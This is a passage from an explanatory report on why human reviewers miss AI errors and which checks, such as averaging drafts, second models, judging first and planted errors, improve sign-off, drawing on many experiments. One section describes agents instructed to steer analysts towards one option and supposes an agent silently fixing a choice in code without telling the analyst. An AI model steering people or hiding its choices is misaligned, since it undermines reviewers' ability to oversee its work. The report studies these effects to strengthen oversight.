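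Confidence ratings did not reveal the influence either. Participants rated their confidence from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on the recommendation). Those who had followed all four leans averaged 71, and those who had rejected at least one averaged 73.

Organisations that ask staff to declare how much they relied on AI therefore can't assume the answers are accurate. Turner, a data scientist, makes a similar point. If an auditor at the bank asked the officer why she used five years of losses, she would give a sound reason. But the auditor might not learn that she would have given an equally sound reason for using twenty years if the agent had favoured that.

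### Persuasion or deference

Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is normally a strength. However, an analyst who accepts an option because the agent recommended it is deferring to the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not establish whether analysts deferred in this way or were persuaded by arguments they would have accepted from anyone.

There is some evidence for both persuasion and deference. Participants could reproduce the agent's arguments, as people who found them convincing would. But on 39% of the choices, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference. The agent also gave its view first on 77% of the choices, when many participants had probably not formed one. Testing the two explanations would require giving some analysts a recommendation without an argument and others the argument without saying that it came from an AI. The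 short explanation in Choi and colleagues' study made no detectable difference, which suggests deference. But a sentence or two about a pension is a much weaker case than a coding agent can make in a discussion with an expert.

Even if every participant was persuaded, the result is a problem for sign-off. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, so participants usually heard only one case. Most accepted whichever option the coin selected. They can't have been responding only to the relative strength of the two cases, because that was the same for everyone. Someone who hears only one case may find it sound and still reach a conclusion that the other case could have changed.

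The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. The researchers suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, which should help an analyst who weighs arguments but do less for one who looks for the agent's preference.

An analyst could also report both results and tell the board that the answer depends on how it defines productivity. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people will do this with an AI at hand. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. With it, participants were right about a third as often but nearly twice as confident.

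Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made those participants follow the AI less. The board can't use that incentive for a choice between two defensible measures, because such a choice has no correct answer to reward.

### How far the result applies

The agents had instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might argue less forcefully or describe both options, which could lower pass-through. But it might also make the choice in its code without mentioning it, which would give the analyst less opportunity to object. The trial doesn't show which effect would be larger.

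The client was fictional, the data were synthetic, and there was only one task. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A credit officer with a decade of experience in property loans would be more likely to have a firm view on recovery rates, and she would be accountable for getting them wrong. She might resist the AI's preference more than the Greenfields analysts did, though the analysts who already had a view often abandoned it.

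The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan before seeing any data stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, so registering late weakens that protection. This matters little for the main finding, because a simple count gives 86% where chance would give 50%. Even if each person's four choices were so closely related that they counted as one, chance would typically move the result by only about 7 percentage points. The late registration matters more for the smaller effects.

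Anthropic was also studying its own product. It had little commercial reason to exaggerate how easily its agent sways experts, but it did have a reason to welcome the trial's finding that people who used the agent did better work. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used AI found serious flaws in the methods or code of 3 of the 50 AI-assisted analyses (6%) and 6 of the 11 done without AI (55%). The AI users also worked faster, taking a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

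Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the 11 chose not to use the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, describes the same problem. Only 20% of respondents regularly used coding agents, and these users were more often junior researchers or at leading universities. The survey cautions that users and non-users probably also differed in ways it could not adjust for. Measuring the agent's effect on quality would require randomly assigning analysts to work with or without it.

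If the agent does prevent serious flaws, an organisation could have good reason to use it despite the high pass-through. But the organisation's usual quality checks would not reveal the agent's influence. A reviewer looking only for serious flaws would have approved 47 of the 50 AI-assisted analyses, including some that recommended extending the service and others that recommended stopping it.

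## Why do competent reviewers miss errors?

Most of the reviewers in these experiments had the skills to find the errors. The radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings knew how to rate mammograms, and the programmers who passed code that ignored refunds could have tested it by entering a refund. Researchers have proposed several causes other than lack of skill, but the quality of the evidence varies widely. In some of the same experiments, reviewers also rejected good advice, so excessive trust can't be the whole explanation.

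### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has already seen. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a grading task in which the right grade was easy to work out. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The list showed four correct answers for some teachers, which made the fair grade 8, and one for others, which made it 2.

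A teacher who kept the suggested grade would be 3 points off. When the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' grades were still off by an average of 1.4 points if it was too low and 1.9 if it was too high. Anchoring may not explain all of this, because no group graded the exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers also said they consider illness or learning difficulties when they grade. But nothing in the exercise pointed to a grade of 5, so the suggestion probably explains much of the gap.

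Seeing an answer early can also help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly improved them if they came afterwards. A credit officer who reads the AI's memo before the loan files is therefore more open to both its good and its bad figures.

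### The value of a check

A reviewer may also skip a check because it costs more than it is worth. Checking pays if:

**chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss if it stays > cost of the check**

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the memo contains a serious error, the officer would find it half the time if she checked, and a missed error would cost the bank $100,000. Her check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000, or $1,000. If it takes four hours at $100 an hour, it costs $400, so the bank should want her to do it.

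As the AI improves, the same check becomes less valuable. The remaining errors may also be harder to find if the improvements mostly remove obvious ones.

| AI's error rate | Chance that the check finds an error | Value to the bank | Value to an officer who bears 10% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 1% | 50% | $500 | $50 |
| 1% | 25% | $250 | $25 |

In the last row, the $400 check no longer pays, even for the bank.

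Improving the AI can even increase the number of errors that officers sign off. If the check has a 50% chance of finding an error, it saves the bank money only when the error rate is above 0.8%. If the rate falls from 0.9% to 0.7%, an officer who follows the formula stops checking, and the share of signed memos with an error rises from 0.45% to 0.7%. The bank still saves money, because its average cost per memo, including the check, falls from $850 to $700, but people outside the bank who suffer from the errors don't benefit.

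Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models this effect. A person can accept an AI's verdict on a job candidate or make the effort to learn the truth. As the AI becomes more accurate, more cases look clear-cut, so the person makes that effort less often and the final decisions can get worse. They improve again as the AI approaches perfection. The model assumes that effort always reveals the truth, which exaggerates how much decisions suffer when people stop checking.

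Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each. Some received AI recommendations that were about 85% accurate, and others received recommendations that were about 75% accurate. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI less. They also did better on a score that combined their decisions with their confidence, but their decisions alone were not statistically significantly better.

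Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes from the same results that recruiters overruled the stronger AI too often, even though they put in less effort than those with the weaker one. By his calculation, recruiters' decisions were 72.3% accurate without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. Recruiters with the stronger AI would have reached about 85% by accepting all its recommendations. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the stronger AI more, which could have caused the difference in effort. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people work less when they believe the AI is good, but poor evidence that a bank should choose a worse one.

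Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from flagging errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, some had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an AI suggestion as wrong, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An officer who has to rewrite every paragraph she objects to may likewise object less often.

### Rare errors

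*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that workers will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. One reason, according to the formula, is that each check is less valuable when errors are rare. Rarity also affects people who are already looking. In a field experiment described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label data for AI systems missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one version, where 10% of the items were targets, they missed more than half.

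Their false alarms also became less common, which means they had become more willing to answer "no" rather than simply careless. That shift is partly sensible. Suppose an odd-looking valuation appears in 80% of memos with a serious error and 10% of sound ones. If 30% of memos contain such an error, a memo with an odd valuation has a 77% chance of being wrong. If only 2% do, the chance is 14%. In the second case, an officer who sees the odd valuation would be right to think the memo is probably sound, but wrong to ignore the valuation, because following it up is still worth about $7,000 if doing so has a 50% chance of catching a real error.

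Adding reviewers may not help if each of them misses most rare errors. If three independent reviewers each miss 55% of errors, a majority vote among them will miss 57%. In the labelling experiment, combining more people's judgments reduced misses in most conditions, but not in the one where individuals missed more than half.

The result supports the suspicion that experiments with many planted errors overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch in ordinary work. The labellers were not reviewing an AI's work, though, so their miss rates don't apply to sign-off.

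### Time pressure, inexperience and low confidence

There is little evidence on whether time pressure makes reviewers miss errors, and they also miss them when they have plenty of time. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate and more confident. Time pressure did not eliminate this pattern. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists had no time limit and still followed a good share of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also had no time limit. They took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions than without them, and on average were no more accurate. More time may allow reviewers to check more carefully, but they don't necessarily do so.

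Experience has mixed effects. It partly protected the mammography readers, but Goulas and colleagues found that longer teaching experience did not significantly change how an AI label affected the grades teachers gave. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the more experienced recruiters benefited more from the weaker AI. With the higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they were more willing to replace its advice with their own judgment. Experience seems to make people more independent, which helps only if they are right often enough when they disagree with the AI.

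Reviewers with low confidence are sometimes right to rely on the AI. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's prediction improved radiologists' uncertain estimates but worsened those in which they had been confident that there was no disease. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so the uncertain ones were right to take its prediction into account. An officer who is unsure of a property's value may also be right to rely on the memo, as long as the AI's figure is better supported than her own.

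### Explanations that persuade

A fluent explanation might make a wrong answer more convincing or help the reader spot the mistake. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, including any mistakes it made.

| What radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
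|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's mistakes, but their results support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when shown the reasoning as when shown the diagnosis alone.

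The radiologists also may not have tested the reasoning. When the step-by-step diagnosis was correct, they followed it 94% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 91% of the time if it did not. Careful checking should have made them more doubtful of the faulty explanations.

Some of the gain came from the AI, because asking it to reason step by step made it right more often. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the AI's correctness, the reasoning format still did better than the other two. But when they kept only the cases in which the AI did equally well in every format, the benefit was no longer significant, and radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. That comparison dropped the cases where the formats differed most, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

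Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list led to poor results because five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the formats were wrong on different cases. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in four, and the list's mistakes may have been more tempting. A radiologist could also have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses without AI.

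### Answers that replace "I don't know"

An officer with an outdated valuation and no reliable rent figures might conclude that she can't estimate the loss on a loan. An AI will usually give her a figure anyway. In five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the AI nearly always got wrong.

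In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

| Experiment | No payment: without AI | No payment: with AI | Payment: without AI | Payment: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers live on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Saved AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
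| Payment explained once | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Payment repeated at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer appears automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The AI produced this effect with brief answers, and people didn't have to ask for them. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when they had access to the AI.

Payment made participants with the AI more accurate, but they still answered far too often. In the experiment that explained the payment once, paid participants with the AI got 17% of the questions right and declined only 2%, so they lost an average of about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for those without the AI. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

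Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI usually got wrong. Newer models answered most of them correctly in many of the researchers' tests, so someone who had never seen the film could reasonably have expected the AI to give the right answer. It is harder to explain why unpaid participants with the AI gave fewer correct answers in total, although they attempted more questions. Some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

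The experiments don't show how often professionals would do the same with a file in front of them. A loan officer can look for the missing rent figures, whereas the participants mostly had to remember a film. Still, once the AI has given a figure for the loan, she may never ask whether the file supports any figure at all.

### Who bears the loss

The calculation of what a check is worth assumed that the bank decides whether to do it. The officer who signs may bear only a small part of the loss from an error, perhaps through a smaller bonus or a damaged reputation. If her share is 10%, the check that is worth $1,000 to the bank is worth $100 to her. If it takes $400 worth of time she needs for other work, she has a reason to skip it even though the bank would want it done.

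Shared responsibility further weakens the incentive to check. If a colleague will also review the memo and independently finds half of the errors, the officer's check adds only $500, because the colleague would have found half of what she finds. If each relies on the other, neither checks, as may have happened with the citations in Lacey v. State Farm.

Some evidence suggests that accountability helps. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people accountable for accuracy relied on automation less and made fewer commission errors, according to Marcoccia and colleagues. Payments had a more limited effect. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, payments helped, but people with the AI were still far less accurate than people without it. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change how the AI's predictions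 affected them. None of these studies tested the threat of being sued or losing a licence, which could matter much more to someone who signs off the analysis.

Incentives can also only prevent mistakes that a person can recognise and avoid. A radiologist who counts the same shadow twice thinks she is using the AI correctly, so paying her to be accurate may not help.

### Too much reliance and too little

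Agarwal and colleagues call the underweighting of an AI's evidence "automation neglect". They prove that this mistake alone can never make decisions worse than they would be without the AI, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only when the evidence justifies it. The radiologists' other mistake, double counting, can make decisions worse.

The researchers calculated how this second mistake should affect the radiologists' estimates. In 21.5% of the assessments, a radiologist who made it would adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. In 53.8% she would adjust it in the right direction but might go too far, and in the remaining 24.7% the AI should help. The radiologists' actual estimates fitted this pattern. With the AI, their average distance from the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.043 in the first group and 0.033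 in the second, and fell by 0.111 in the third. Weighted by group size, these changes almost cancel out, which is why average accuracy did not improve.

These radiologists were therefore relying on the AI both too little and too much. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them, and someone who combined both sources correctly would have been more accurate than 86%. Since the radiologists didn't do this, Agarwal and colleagues found it best to give most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. If a radiologist's reading costs about $10 and a missed disease costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. Even if a missed disease has a very high cost, a radiologist should be involved in only about half of cases.

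The Greek teachers show that people can distrust AI in general and still defer to it. For half of them, a label attributed the suggested grade to an AI instead of a colleague. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance between the teachers' own grades and the fair grade by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When it was too lenient, the label had no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. However, Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two cases when they analyse them together.

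The paper's explanation is that teachers see a harsh AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings, in which teachers judged the AI less able than a colleague in both cases. But teachers gave the ratings after choosing a grade, so the grade may have influenced them. The effect of the label is better established than the reason for it. It is also small compared with the 1.4 points by which teachers missed the fair grade when the harsh suggestion came from a colleague, so most of the failure to correct the grade had nothing to do with AI.

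People seem to rely less on advice when they already have an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of research on advice which found that people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer when averaging the two would have been more accurate. Participants in the film experiments often had no answer of their own and accepted the AI's. Reviewers are therefore most likely to rely on the AI too much when they have not formed a view and checking takes a lot of time or effort, and too little when they have a firm view and the AI is more accurate than they are. The Greenfields analysts were an exception, and often gave up a view when the agent argued against it.

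Whether reviewers do more damage by rejecting correct advice or by accepting wrong advice depends on how often the AI is right. With step-by-step reasoning, Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rejected 6–9% of correct diagnoses and accepted 30% of wrong ones. The AI was right in 80% of cases, so out of 100 diagnoses they rejected five to seven correct ones and accepted six wrong ones. At the same rates, with an AI that was right 98% of the time, they would reject six to nine correct diagnoses and accept fewer than one wrong one. In practice they would probably reject less advice, both correct and wrong, because people tend to defer more once they learn that an AI is nearly always right. How much a reviewer should defer also depends on the harm each mistake causes, since a missed cancer can do far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

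## Which checks make sign-off catch more, and do the rules require them?

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much when some of them trust the AI too much and others too little. It also doesn't reduce variation in the AI's output. Each check addresses a particular kind of error and leaves others in place.

| Problem | Checks aimed at it | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
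| Model noise | Run the same request several times and show the spread | Context noise and bias |
| Context noise | Vary the wording and file order, and have a colleague write the request | Bias |
| Bias that all the drafts share | Use a different method, or a reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer | Mistakes in the files that everyone reads |
| Too much deference | Have the reviewer judge first, have the AI argue both sides, and plant errors to measure the catch rate | The AI's own noise and bias |

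### Averaging several drafts

If the bank averages *n* drafts from an identical request, it divides the model noise by *n*. The context error stays, because the same wording and file order affect every draft. The variance of the signed figure becomes:

***w*²(σm²/*n* + σc²) + (1 − *w*)²σH²**

In the bank example, five drafts reduce it from 37.3 to 29.1. A thousand drafts would reduce it only to 27.1, so most of the reduction comes from the first few.

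If each of the five requests has its own wording and file order, and the resulting errors are independent, the variance falls to 10.7. But the errors can easily be correlated, because an officer who writes all five requests may give them the same slant, and an AI that rewords her original request may preserve its slant. If the context errors of any two requests have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the five requests reduces the context variance from 36 to 21.6 rather than to 7.2. The table adds this case and also shows what happens if the AI's figure is $12 million too high on average.

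| What the officer receives | Mean squared error, unbiased AI | Mean squared error, AI $12 million too high |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| One draft | 37.3 | 129.4 |
| Average of five identical requests | 29.1 | 121.2 |
| Average of five varied requests, related errors | 19.9 | 112.0 |
| Average of five varied requests, independent errors | 10.7 | 102.8 |

Averaging removes none of the bias. Even with five independent requests, the officer would do slightly worse with the biased AI than without it, and the drafts' close agreement might make her more confident.

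The runs also have to be separate. If the officer asks for a second estimate in the same chat, the AI can read its first one and may copy it, as Gao and Xiao's agents copied the methods in the reports they saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public bodies can check their AI systems, warns that agreement among configurations from one model family is not independent evidence, so changing the settings on the same model isn't enough either.

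When half of the officer's own error leaked into the AI's figure, the variance of the signed figure rose from 37 to 69. Having a colleague who doesn't know her estimate write the request would prevent this leak and return the variance to 37. The bank should still vary the requests, because the colleague will have habits of wording too.

### Votes and visible spread

A reviewer can take the majority of repeated answers to a yes-or-no question, even though she can't average them. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, gives an example where a user asks how a paper's introduction, results and conclusion are connected, although the text comes from different articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the mismatch in three of five fresh conversations. The majority answer was right for six of the nine models tested.

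For the other three models, a majority vote did not produce the right answer. Voting returns a model's usual answer more often, whether right or wrong. If a model detects such a problem on 60% of runs, a majority of five runs will detect it 68% of the time, but if the model detects it on only 40% of runs, the majority will detect it 32% of the time.

Averages and votes also hide disagreement the reviewer might want to see. If three drafts use five years of losses and two use twenty, the officer needs to choose a period and give her reasons, but an average of the two methods would hide that choice. She would learn more from a memo that included the range of the drafts, $47 million to $59 million, than from one with only the $53 million estimate.

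Some indirect evidence suggests that this would change how people use the answer. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites research in which showing several versions of an AI's output exposed its limitations and reduced overreliance. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants submitted the AI's answer about 75% of the time overall, but only 62% when its response was inconsistent. The answer's correctness had no statistically significant effect on how often they used it, presumably because the questions were too obscure for them to judge.

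People can therefore notice inconsistency even when they can't recognise a mistake. But they may rely less on an inconsistent answer without correcting it. Consistent answers can also create false confidence, because an AI that overlooks the lapsed guarantee every time will produce five drafts that agree.

### A second model or a second reader

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested whether different AI systems find different errors. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, though he did not vary the temperature.

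This is good evidence for using a different model instead of rerunning the same one, at least for finding errors in a document. But the systems still missed some of the same errors. If each had missed errors independently at its own rate, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. One deletion removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

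A second AI might likewise correct a wrong figure in the memo but fail to notice that the memo leaves out a loan. A simple program that compares the memo with the bank's list of loans would find the missing one every time. The program is less capable than an LLM, but it is a more independent check because its failures have little to do with the LLM's.

Running another model costs little, but reading its comments takes a lot of time. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper and made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which about seven identified a planted error. At two minutes a comment, a reviewer would need an hour and 42 minutes per paper. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper before anyone removed duplicates. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure false alarms.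 He also used an AI to classify whether each comment matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results.

Another person may add more independent information than another model. In the data from Shi and colleagues, unaided people's errors were less correlated with a model's errors than two models' errors were with each other. But it is hard to know whom to believe when a person and a model disagree. The researchers' automatic rules did not solve this problem, even when the researchers picked the best rules after seeing the results.

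In independent double reading, two people examine the same case without seeing each other's conclusions. Suppose each officer catches 40% of the memo's errors. Together they will catch 64% if their misses are independent, but only 54% if their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Either way, the bank pays for twice the reading time. If the second officer sees the first one's signature, she may defer to it, and the gain could be smaller still.

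In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than reading by two radiologists, so double reading is not always better than using AI. But the trial doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes a second, independent radiologist would catch, which a hospital would need to know before adding one.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and other safety-critical work, and its results were mixed before anyone applied it to AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to recognise cognitive errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes on written cases. In another study, training medical students in cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors.

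*To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. It built on evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating its content, so they need a reason to engage with it. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants tended to find the most effective versions frustrating.

Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. These methods worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not help participants catch errors either.

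The trial by Everett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, compares the two orders most directly. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own, and the other group diagnosed each case first. In both groups, the AI then summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

| Measure | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
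| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who used the AI only for the required steps | 11% | 33% |

Doctors who had only conventional resources scored 75%, so both orders helped. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

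Judging first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

These results give little support for the idea that doctors do better on average when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. They are weaker evidence on whether judging first helps doctors catch errors, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it. When the advice is that good, making doctors more independent of it can do little to raise their scores. In the doctor-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps still fell in 12 of 146 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer, and rose in 52.

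The doctor-first group also pasted their diagnoses into the chat, which often led the AI to repeat them. A better procedure would keep the human and AI answers independent. The credit officer could write down her own figure and keep it to herself until a colleague has obtained the AI's, then compare the two. The trial did not test this arrangement.

Whether the officer should defer less depends on the AI's bias and how much of its noise the bank has already removed. Suppose judging first lowers her deference weight from 0.8 to 0.5.

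| Mean squared error | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, unbiased AI | 37 | 38 |
| Five varied drafts, unbiased AI | 11 | 28 |
| One draft, AI $12 million too high | 129 | 74 |
| Five varied drafts, AI $12 million too high | 103 | 64 |

Judging first barely matters when the officer sees one draft from an unbiased AI. If the bank has averaged out most of that AI's noise, judging first makes her figures worse, because she gives too little weight to a very good estimate. If the AI is badly biased, judging first improves her figures more than averaging does. A bank that doesn't know its AI's bias can have officers judge first to guard against it, but their figures will be somewhat less accurate if the AI turns out to be good.

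Recording a first judgment also shows how far a person moves after seeing the AI's advice, even if it doesn't change the result. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, uses a standard procedure in which participants make a prediction, see the advice, then make a final decision. If the bank recorded both judgments, it could estimate *w* for each officer and check whether they move towards the AI as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

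### Questions about the AI's plan

An agent's task may be too long for the reviewer to do themselves before checking the agent's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead tried asking people about the AI's plan, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a comparison group did neither.

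People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who considered changes to a step. The abstract describes the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the comparison group. The prompts did not measurably increase participants' reported effort, and participants rated the less effective prompt as more helpful. An organisation therefore can't choose between such prompts by asking staff which they prefer.

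### Warnings and confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues, who found that trained doctors often followed errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations, tested a remedy in a randomised trial posted in June 2026. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI each worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

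Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a coloured signal for each case. The colour depended on the average of three LLMs' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a small change to the screen can help trained professionals when some of the advice is wrong. The published average doesn't show how the gain was split between the three flawed cases and the others. If the signals helped only on the flawed cases, the gain on those would be about 15 points. The confidence interval also includes effects too small to matter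 much.

The trial doesn't show which part of the intervention worked. The benchmark accuracy may have made doctors more careful in general, or they may have used the colours to decide which cases to distrust. If most of the effect came from the colours, the trial tested second-model review as much as a nudge.

The trial's errors were planted, which may make them unusually easy for other models to flag. According to the registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also underlies the system giving the advice. An error inserted by a researcher may look wrong to all three because the model did not make it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the raters are more likely to share it, and the signal is more likely to be reassuring. A trial using the AI's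 natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

The wording of a warning can matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting to test whether warnings reduce the influence of a biased AI. In one, they described the AI by either its accuracy or its risk of error, and stressing the risk worked better. "Wrong in one memo out of ten" may therefore make an officer more careful than the equivalent "90% accurate".

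Another option is to have the AI flag features of a case instead of recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without it.

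At the bank, the AI could point out that a valuation is five years old without estimating the loss. The officer would then have to work out the consequences herself, so a biased estimate couldn't mislead her, but she also wouldn't have the AI's help when its estimate would have been good.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggested that an agent could argue for each option, but they did not test the idea. Evidence from related designs is discouraging. Raters who saw several candidate answers usually missed the right one when the AI's top answer was wrong, and radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses often followed a wrong one. But neither design made an equally strong case for each option. A direct test could repeat the Greenfields trial with agents that argue both sides and measure how far the 72-point effect falls.

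### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

None of these checks measures how many errors an organisation's own reviewers catch. The organisation can measure this by planting known errors in a few memos, recording which ones the reviewers correct, and removing the rest before anyone relies on the figures. Many airports already test security screeners this way. They project images of prohibited items into X-ray pictures of real luggage, record whether the screener notices, and give immediate feedback. Screeners also see threats more often as a result, which helps because people miss more of what they seldom see. Aviation security rules published by Gibraltar Laws have a separate section on the technique.

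Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out how to do this for professional checking. The test needs sound cases as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate. A measure from signal detection theory combines the two results:

***d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)**

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. A reviewer who can't tell faulty memos from sound ones scores 0. An officer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly questions 5% of sound memos scores 1.4. A colleague who catches 60% but questions 20% of sound memos scores 1.1. The colleague catches more errors because she is more suspicious of all memos, but she is worse at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

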